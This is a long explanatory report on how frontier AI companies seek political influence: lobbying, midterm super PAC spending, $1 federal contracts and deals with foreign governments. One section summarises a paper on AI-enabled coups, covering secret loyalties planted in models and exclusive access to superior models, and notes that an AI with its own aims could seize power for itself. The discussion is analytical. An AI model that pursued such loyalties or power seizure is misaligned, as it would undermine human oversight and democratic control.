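Tesla's share price nearly doubled in the six weeks after the 2024 election, presumably because investors expected Musk's access to government to help the company, for instance with rules for self-driving cars. The shares had lost the whole gain by March 2025, but in December 2024 Musk's politics still looked very profitable.

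Musk's behaviour in 2025 is more informative because by then he knew about the cost to Tesla. He stayed in government for some time after investors complained, which suggests that he valued the work for something other than Tesla's near-term revenue. In April, as Tesla reported a 71% fall in quarterly profit, he said he would spend much less time on government work. In June he publicly attacked Trump's budget bill for adding to the deficit, and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. A man who wanted power above all would probably have kept quiet about the bill. Musk may have attacked it because he cares about government spending, or because he lost his temper.

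So Musk's pursuit of influence probably cost Tesla revenue, and he knowingly accepted some of that loss. But Tesla isn't a frontier AI company. Musk also controlled SpaceX, which depends much more on government contracts, so he could rationally have risked Tesla's sales to benefit his other businesses.

### Why AI might make power more valuable

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) provides the theoretical case for this view. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize or keep control of a state without the help that such groups have always needed. The paper describes this opportunity but doesn't accuse any company's leaders of planning to exploit it.

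Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to collect taxes. They can refuse, and widespread refusal has ended many coups. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check, especially if loyal to one person instead of to the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think leaders might demand such loyalty openly, for instance when a head of state replaces human forces with machines. Someone inside a lab might also build in a secret loyalty that remains when governments and armies adopt the lab's models. And a few people might get exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

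A leader who needs fewer helpers is more likely to get them all to cooperate. If a president who wants to cancel an election needs ten groups to cooperate, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about one in a thousand. If AI can replace seven of the groups, the chance that the other three agree is one in eight. Real groups watch one another and often switch sides together, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the chance rises steeply as people become easier to replace.

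If a few people could hold power without needing anyone's consent, influence over government would be worth more relative to sales. That influence is normally limited and temporary, because officials resist and voters change their minds. Without those limits, a place among the people in power might be worth more than any company, and could last much longer. Money would be worth less, because the people in power could confiscate it. A founder who expected this would care less about next year's revenue than about helping decide how the state uses AI.

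By the same reasoning, a founder who does not want power but fears that a rival or a president would use AI in this way would also want influence, to prevent it. Influence is therefore more valuable under the policy and protection views too. The argument explains why a leader might seek power, but it can't show that any leader does.

### Objections to the view

This view's most obvious weakness is the lack of direct evidence. In the published emails, no founder asks for power over a government. The founders mostly suspect each other of wanting too much control, and Musk's demands concerned a company he was expected to fund. The absence of a confession is not evidence for the view, even though ambitious people might not put such things in writing.

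Competition also makes this kind of power hard to gain. Several companies train models of similar ability, so if one company's leader tried to dominate a government, officials could turn to another lab. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies exclusive access to advanced AI as one of the main dangers, but that would require a much larger lead than any company has kept so far. This protection could weaken if a lab used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead, or if the government helped one lab absorb the others.

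A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since few humans would be left to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power for itself. A founder who worries about AI safety should therefore find seizing power this way less attractive, although founders who underestimate the danger might not.

States also have far more coercive power than companies. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline with one letter, and no AI company has an army or a police force. A head of state is therefore much better placed than a chief executive to use AI to seize power. A founder could offer to supply the AI in return for a share of power, but would then depend on a ruler who controlled the soldiers and could look for another supplier.

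## How much the companies spend on politics, and what the 2026 elections returned

All four views predict that AI companies will spend money on politics, so the spending alone does little to show which view is right. The amounts, timing and choice of candidates are more informative.

### Federal lobbying

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a federal lobbyist four years ago, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending first passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

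The table gives each company's reported spending in millions of dollars.

| Quarter | Meta | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.5 | 3.4 | about 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's figure for the last quarter of 2025 is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other three quarters from its $3.1 million total for the year. OpenAI's figures leave out its nonprofit, which spent another $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios (2025). Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts 2025 spending by Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $16.6 million, about $3.4 million more than the total of the table's four quarters, presumably because it includes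 other filings from the same group of companies.

Meta and Google still spend much more than the two labs, but a lot of their lobbying is about children's safety online, privacy, advertising and competition law. Of the quarters in the table, Meta spent the most in one when it was fighting a federal antitrust case, as Axios (2025) noted. Meta seems to have been seeking protection, but it also spent heavily in the first quarter of 2026, so part of the peak may be seasonal.

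The filings allow a rough test of the protection view's prediction about timing. Anthropic's lobbying spending roughly doubled from the previous quarter in the first quarter of 2026, when its dispute with the Pentagon peaked, while OpenAI's rose by less than a fifth. Anthropic also reported lobbying on defence procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable-use policy, which were the subjects of the dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). This fits the protection view well, but Anthropic's revenue was also growing much faster than OpenAI's, so some of the increase may just reflect a growing company expanding its Washington office.

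The export-control order of June 2026 is harder to use as a test. Stan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports that Anthropic's spending rose 26% and OpenAI's almost 18% in the second quarter, but the order came 18 days before that quarter ended, so any reaction should show up mainly in the third. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of a government watchdog, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined from July to September, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Because this total covers all three companies, it can't be used to tell whether Anthropic's lobbying grew faster than that of companies the order did not touch.

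POGO's total also isn't comparable with the figures in the table. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. Double counting may explain the gap. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure is meant to include what it paid outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports would count those fees twice. If POGO used the same method throughout, its growth rates are more reliable than its dollar total.

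The labs are still small spenders by Washington standards. LegiList counts $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, of which OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $6 million, or just over 0.1 percent.

### Who pays for the election campaigns

Much more money has gone into elections. Before the 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits tied to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Only part of this money came from companies, and some donors paid for campaigns against each other. The center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, nonetheless describes the donors as one small group seeking favourable policies.

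The biggest group is Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the money to Brockman and OpenAI's investors, though headlines often call it OpenAI's. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI itself among the industry's donors, so the company may have given to another group.

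Meta uses company money. *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025) reports that Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two committees of its own, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Both concentrate on state elections, so counts of congressional races mostly leave them out.

Anthropic also gave $40 million of company money, in two equal gifts, to Public First Action, the nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a related super PAC, Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, a committee that donates directly to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

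| Whose money | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action; Meta's pledge to its own committees |
| Investors and executives | The first $100 million for Leading the Future; Amodei's $1 million |
| Employees | AnthroPAC; gifts to the Public First super PAC |
| Undisclosed donors | Up to $60 million of the first $80 million that Public First Action raised |

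Only the first row is direct evidence of what a company wants. OpenAI's board did not have to approve Brockman's donations, and its shareholders did not pay for them. An outsider can infer almost nothing about motive from the last row, since the donors could be worried parents, AI employees or a competitor of OpenAI.

### What Anthropic's $40 million may pay for

Press reports differ on whether Anthropic is paying for election campaigns. Bloomberg Government covered the company's first gift, announced in February, under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Rogelberg describes the New York primary as a fight between two AI companies and counts spending by groups linked to Public First Action as Anthropic's.

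Anthropic said in July that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. Its February announcement mentioned public education but no such ban. Anthropic may have applied the limit from the start without publicising it, or added it later. It may also have had a legal motive, because federal contractors are barred from giving to super PACs, and a gift that reached one through a nonprofit could look like a way around the rule.

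Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that supports Democrats, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios. But Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of the group's money by then, so the group could easily have paid for the transfer with other donors' money. These figures are not evidence that it broke Anthropic's terms.

Because money is interchangeable, the terms matter less than they seem to. If the group had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift could cover that work and free the other donors' money for elections. If the group would have done little educational work without Anthropic, the gift freed little money. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and only the group's internal budgets could show where. The headline about candidates was therefore wrong about what Anthropic's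 dollars could buy, but Anthropic may still have helped pay for election campaigns indirectly.

### Forty million dollars and a $17 billion quarter

Anthropic's $40 million looks large next to its lobbying but very small next to its revenue:

$40 million ÷ $17 billion = 0.24%

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, enough to cover the whole sum in a little over five hours. Covering the $3.5 million it spent on lobbying in the first half of the year would take less than half an hour more.

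A company that cares only about profit could justify the gifts without assuming that they achieve much. They pay for themselves if

fall in the chance of a loss × size of the loss ≥ cost

The $40 million in gifts would break even against a possible $2 billion loss if they made that loss two percentage points less likely, since 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million. The reduction would have to be eight points for a $500 million loss and 0.4 points for a $10 billion loss.

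A $2 billion loss, about 11 days of Anthropic's revenue, is plausible. The June order kept one of its models offline for 18 days. If the order had covered all its models, Anthropic would have lost more than $3 billion in sales at the third-quarter rate. Most of that would have been lost profit, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing whether or not customers use it.

But the gifts could also make a loss more likely by annoying the White House. If they raised the chance of a $2 billion loss by two percentage points, they would add $40 million in expected losses to the $40 million given, for a total expected cost of $80 million.

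The small ratio shows that Anthropic did not have to choose between these gifts and its near-term revenue. The donations are therefore weak evidence of sincerity, because they reveal little about what the company would do if it had to give up much more. They are equally weak evidence of a hidden commercial plan, because an executive who thought the gifts improved AI policy, and valued that improvement at $40 million, would have approved them as readily as one who wanted to avoid a $2 billion loss.

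The ratio also doesn't show that politics matters little to Anthropic. Spending ten times as much would have taken only 2.4% of one quarter's revenue, but the extra money might have bought little beyond more advertisements.

Executives' donations are better compared with their personal wealth than with company revenue. The $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman gave to MAGA Inc. was less than 0.1% of Greg's $30 billion stake in OpenAI. The same share of $100,000 would be about $83. A gift that small relative to his wealth could come from strong convictions, a business plan or a passing enthusiasm.

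### The crypto industry's method

The AI groups borrowed their strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Sledge describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who wanted stricter regulation, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties.

Much of such a fund's influence comes from the threat of using it. Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democrat from Ohio, lost his Senate seat that year. White (2026) recalls in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Leading the Future seems to have wanted the same reputation. At the end of June 2026, it still had $31.5 million in the bank after transferring $20 million to its affiliates.

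Unlike the crypto industry, which mostly wants the same thing from Congress, AI donors are split between those who want more regulation and those who want less. By late June, groups that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 races, and groups that opposed it had spent $22 million, according to figures that Rogelberg cites from Transformer, a publication that tracks the filings. This election spending contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Leading the Future still had far more money in reserve.

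The split between Leading the Future and Public First weakens the threat that made the crypto group Fairshake effective. Legislators had good reason to give in when they faced only crypto money, but one who angers Leading the Future can hope that Public First will pay for a defence. Some of the two groups' spending also cancels out.

### The New York primary

The two AI networks directly opposed each other in only one big race, the Democratic primary of 23 June in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers part of Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, ran as a champion of AI regulation. Leading the Future tried to defeat him, while the Public First network supported him.

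Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Rogelberg counted $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The totals probably differ because Rogelberg included other groups that favoured AI safety.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Neither network had spent much to elect Lasher. After the result, he told them "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He then promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores.

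The result is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money worked. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores also had more than twice as much AI money on his side as against him. Leading the Future gained very little on AI policy for its $8 million, since the district will still have a representative who wants regulation.

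Leading the Future may have gained more outside New York. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both sides were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would target them if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that it would support them if they did. Both signals were muddled, because Public First's candidate lost despite the support and Leading the Future's target gave way to someone with similar views.

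This race also shows that a donor's choice of candidates reveals which rules the donor wants, but rarely whether the motive is policy or commercial. Someone who believed that state AI laws would hold back medicine would have opposed Bores, and so would an investor who wanted cheaper compliance.

### The general election

The AI groups became more cautious after the New York primary. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent modestly and mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate political money, thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI they had not asked for.

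Claypool's explanation is plausible but not the only one. Political parties already spend heavily on close general elections, so an extra million dollars has less effect there than in a low-profile primary. A committee that mainly wants good relations with the next Congress also has little reason to antagonize a candidate who may win.

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, reported the next morning that crypto and AI groups had spent $250 million on the midterms. By then, the side they backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the spending to crypto groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI groups. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying unsuccessfully to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

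AI groups had spent money in nine of the 12 races, either in the primary or in the general election.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result for them |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
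| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), $612,000 against her | Split; Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

These sums come to about $10 million, less than a sixth of what crypto groups spent in Ohio alone, so White's headline result mostly reflects crypto spending. The AI groups also did badly, losing six of the eight races where they spent on only one side. But all six losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats won Congress, so they might have lost whatever the AI groups did.

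The table also mixes groups with different aims. The Public First network, which wants more regulation, supported the losing Republican in Alabama and helped the winners in Colorado and Nebraska. Much of the Colorado money came from an AI-focused super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. The money in Michigan, Maine and Iowa came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. Treating the table as one industry's record would count Rutinel's victory as a success for donors who probably did not want it.

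### Why win rates mislead

A political committee can have a high win rate without changing any result. Suppose it gives $100,000 to each of 90 candidates who are sure to win and $5 million to each of 10 candidates in close races. If six of the 10 lose, the committee can truthfully say that 94% of its candidates won. But $30 million of its $59 million went to losers, and the $9 million it gave to candidates in safe seats didn't change who won.

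Fairshake's results were similar. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White's *Election results* classes a general-election race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party.

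A better measure would be how much the money changed each candidate's chance of winning. A candidate with a 98% chance can gain at most two percentage points, so donating to a safe candidate who then wins achieves almost nothing by this measure. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the money, especially in a race like New York's, where both sides spent millions.

Giving to a safe candidate can still make sense, because the winner will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped. A safe seat can also have a close primary, as in Manhattan, and the winner is then almost certain to go to Congress. So spending in safe seats is consistent with buying goodwill, which fits the investment and protection views. It fits the policy view less well, because a donor who wanted to change AI policy would normally try to change who wins, though such a donor also needs allies in office.

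It is still unknown how much goodwill the AI groups' spending earned. Legislators elected in November have yet to vote on an AI bill, and they may reward or punish the industry for reasons unrelated to donations. They have room to choose because AI is still a low priority for voters. In a survey that Rogelberg cites, it had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked only 29th of 39.

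### How each side describes the outcome

The two AI networks judge themselves by different standards. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, told Axios in the summer that its money would help build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, every friendly candidate who wins counts as a success, even one in a safe seat who would have won anyway.

On 30 June, a week after Bores lost, Axios reported that Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, had said the group's effort to counter opponents of regulation "is winning". Carson pointed to its fundraising, including $20 million in the previous 10 days, and to voters who wanted safeguards. The organisers said that anger at the other side's spending, including Leading the Future's, had brought in donations.

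Independent observers were less impressed with the industry's side. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their money into victories. In June, Kovacevich had said it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. He also expected a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan AI regulation regardless of the spending. If that happens, Public First can claim a victory it may have done little to cause, and Leading the Future can claim that it kept the law from being stricter.

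## Whether government contracts are sought for money or for standing

Government contracts normally bring in income, but in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic began charging US federal agencies $1 each for their products. That price was too low to matter as income, so the companies must have wanted something else from the deals, such as later sales or goodwill.

### The dollar deals

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. Through its OneGov programme, it asks technology companies for a single price that every agency can use. On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 for a year. OpenAI also offered training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced a similar deal with Anthropic, which lasted up to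 a year, included technical support, and was open to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google and xAI soon offered even lower prices.

| Company | First terms | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year, from August 2025 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for up to a year, from August 2025 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
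| Google | $0.47 per agency, from August 2025 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency for 18 months, from September 2025 | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

The current terms come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list for agencies.

Agencies had been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. xAI's model, Grok, had cost $25.67 per person for an order of 501 to 750 licences, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA announces deal with Musk’s xAI for heavily discounted access*.

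GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That is $400 per employee, about the price of two ChatGPT subscriptions. The companies gave up much less, because agencies would never have bought a licence for everyone at the old price. For one product, the sales lost are

employees × share who would have had a paid licence × old price

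OpenAI lost about $670 million a year (3.5 million × $191) if every employee would otherwise have had a licence, and $67 million if only one in ten would have. It also paid for the computing the extra users consumed.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI deals (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*). OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October. Agencies now pay half the normal price for each token, a short piece of text that AI companies use to measure usage. The agreement has no minimum order, and state and local governments can also use the discount. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then also began charging for usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has kept its 47-cent price, extending it more than once (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

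### Four reasons to sell at a loss

There are at least four explanations for the low prices, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Loss leader | The company charges something close to normal prices once the offer ends |
| Habit and switching costs | Agencies keep the product even if a competitor's is as good or cheaper |
| Reference | Private customers buy more because the government is a customer |
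| Access to officials | The company keeps its price low while it needs goodwill, and officials treat it better in return |

OpenAI and Anthropic started charging, as the loss-leader explanation predicts. Google did not, although its reseller, Carahsoft, had said on its website that customers "must renew at a per user price". Google can pay for a long promotion out of its advertising profits, and it may hope to win over agencies that now have to pay its competitors.

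Anthropic, Google and xAI signed their deals after OpenAI, and may have cut their prices mainly to stop it from becoming the government's default supplier. All four companies signed within about seven weeks. Once OpenAI was charging $1, a competitor asking for $191 per user would have sold very little.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, has made the most detailed case that the low prices create dependence. She argues, FedScoop reports, that staff build months of work around a product, so an agency that switches faces disruption as well as the price of new licences. Before the offers ended, she warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Federal procurement rules also caution against suppliers that initially price below cost. ProPublica sees a precedent in Microsoft's offer to the Biden administration of $150 million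 in technical services and a "free" security upgrade.

The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025. Ten months later, as the $1 offer was ending, the department said it would buy Claude without a competition because only Anthropic could continue the existing service (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). It listed needs such as chat, drafting and summarising, which several companies' models can meet. Tillipman thought the notice amounted to an admission of dependence, and questioned whether the inconvenience of switching was a proper reason to avoid competition.

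But agencies can switch when they have to. After Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration began moving Elsa, its staff chatbot, from Claude to Google's Gemini. The Pentagon said in a statement quoted by Fortune that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June. So switching costs may keep a satisfied department with its supplier, but they don't protect the supplier if the president orders agencies to drop it.

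The new prices also suggest that agencies kept more leverage than Tillipman expected. They got discounts of 40% and 50% with no minimum spending, probably because each supplier had at least three competitors. GSA describes OpenAI's pricing as stable, but a percentage discount doesn't protect agencies if normal prices rise. Paying by usage also makes the bill harder to predict. Wilkinson cites a Forrester analyst who warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

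The best evidence for the third explanation is how other customers reacted when Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. After the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic told a court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts about being associated with it. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists some of the effects, including a customer that halved a $10 million contract. This shows that public condemnation by the government can frighten private buyers. It doesn't show that they would have bought more because the health department used Claude, and a $1 contract is a weak recommendation because almost anyone would accept the product at that price.

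### Did the discounts buy access?

An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the $1 offer "is not about the price — it is about power" and would increase industry capture. A discount could create useful contacts, because Anthropic and xAI both promised technical help, which puts their staff in regular touch with the people who run government systems. But the article describes a possible effect of the deals, which is not evidence of why the companies made them.

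xAI's agreement looks the most political. It came days after Trump and Musk shook hands in public for the first time since their quarrel, and Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, read it as a sign of warmer relations. The handshake came first, however, so better relations may have helped xAI get the deal. GSA was also collecting every major American model, and GSA (2025) presented Grok as the last one it needed.

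Musk had an unusual reason to want the federal government's goodwill, because SpaceX's government launch contracts are worth far more than Grok could have earned from federal licences. Offering Grok to the government at a low price would be worthwhile for him if it made trouble over those contracts even slightly less likely.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a discount does not protect a company's standing with officials. It offered agencies the same $1 price as OpenAI, and Trump ordered its removal about six months later. Anthropic also began charging agencies in October, while it was still fighting the Pentagon in court and needed goodwill more than any of its competitors did. A company that used low prices mainly to please officials would probably have waited. But OpenAI had already made the same change, so Anthropic risked little by following.

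The discount may also have earned Anthropic standing with the civil servants who use its product. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that weekly users of its government product rose about eightfold after February, despite Trump's order, and that about 500 federal, state and local organisations now use Claude. The health department's effort to keep Claude suggests such users can become allies. They couldn't prevent the ban, but they give an agency a practical reason to ask for exceptions or to return to Claude when the dispute eases.

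### How much revenue comes from governments

Anthropic's court filings give the best estimate of the public sector's share. The head of its public-sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from that business in 2026, and more than $150 million of annual revenue depended on existing and expected defence contracts. In early March the whole company was earning at a rate of just over $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). The public sector's expected share was therefore

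$0.5 billion ÷ $19 billion = 2.6%

By the third quarter Anthropic was earning $17 billion every three months, or $68 billion a year. The same $500 million would be 0.7% of that. Anthropic was trying to convince a judge that the government had done it serious harm, so it had no reason to understate these sums.

The October discount provides a rough check. Anthropic says the agreement should save governments $1 billion. If that is 40% of the normal price, the usage would normally cost $2.5 billion, and governments would pay $1.5 billion. Over about 27 months, that is nearly $670 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The savings figure is a forecast in a sales announcement, so actual revenue could be much lower.

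OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over a million users in federal, state and local government. At the old price of $191, a million users would bring in $191 million a year, about 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, would add about another 0.5% even if the Pentagon paid the full amount in one year.

Governments supply perhaps 1% of revenue at the two labs. For Anthropic, that is still hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Ramasamy expected its government business to reach several billion within five years. If a year of discounts cost tens of millions in lost sales and helped win even part of that business, the discounts were an ordinary commercial investment and need no political explanation.

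The government's power over the other 99% of a lab's revenue matters much more to the lab than what the government spends on its products. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be four times the revenue Anthropic expected from the whole public sector. A lab therefore has good reason to value its standing with the government above its government contracts, though Anthropic's experience suggests that low-priced contracts are a poor way to secure that standing.

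### OpenAI for Countries and the Gulf

Governments in the United States are mainly customers of AI labs, but foreign governments can also supply land, electricity and capital, which the labs need more than licence fees.

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. The company offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and set up funds for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would help pay and invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase and said it would coordinate them with the US government.

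The first was in the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, agreed to build a data centre with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

OpenAI got access to a large amount of computing without paying to build it. The Emirates got advanced computing on their own territory and a close relationship with a leading lab, and promised to invest in American AI infrastructure.

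The project depended on Washington because the Emirates needed US permission to import the most advanced Nvidia chips. Influence and revenue were therefore not alternatives in this case. OpenAI needed good standing with the US government before it could benefit from the Emirates' money or get the computing, and the sales that computing would support.

Anthropic, by contrast, opposed large AI training centres in the Gulf because it did not want authoritarian governments to control them, but it was willing to take the region's money. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei wrote that he was not happy about enriching such governments but that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September. Anthropic seems to have compromised on its principles to stay at the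 frontier, which is consistent with the policy view, but an ordinary company short of capital would have made the same choice.

### Britain and India

The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Neither was legally binding or committed the government to buy anything. OpenAI agreed to explore uses of AI in areas such as justice and education, to consider investing in British data centres, and to share technical information with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The government could announce a partnership with a famous company while spending almost nothing. In exchange, the companies got regular contact with ministers and an early view of what departments might buy.

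Some business followed the memoranda. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to provide ChatGPT to 2,500 of its staff, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for job-seekers on its main public website. The memoranda may have helped, but OpenAI and Anthropic were obvious candidates for such work anyway. These projects were tiny compared with the labs' total revenue.

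Both labs also hired former British politicians. In October 2025 Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. While in office he hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the institute that tests Anthropic's models. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs advised him not to lobby the British government for his new employers, and he said he would give his pay to charity. In December OpenAI hired George Osborne, who ran the British finance ministry from 2010 to 2016, to lead OpenAI for Countries.

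The two jobs suggest different aims. Osborne was hired to negotiate deals with governments, so OpenAI could judge his success by the data centres and customers he brought in. Sunak was hired to advise on world politics and the economy, which is harder to connect to sales. Anthropic may have wanted his judgement, his contacts or the reassurance his name gives other governments. The ban on lobbying ruled out only the most direct use of his contacts.

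In India, consumers and businesses are a much larger potential market than the government. In August 2025 OpenAI promised to distribute about half a million ChatGPT licences to teachers and students, partly through the education ministry. In February 2026 it agreed to pay the Tata group for data-centre capacity, starting at 100 megawatts. The government gets training for teachers and more computing capacity inside the country, while OpenAI gets students who may keep using ChatGPT when they start work. The licence distribution resembles the $1 offers to US agencies, except that the later customers would mostly be private.

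### Whether governments can keep alternatives

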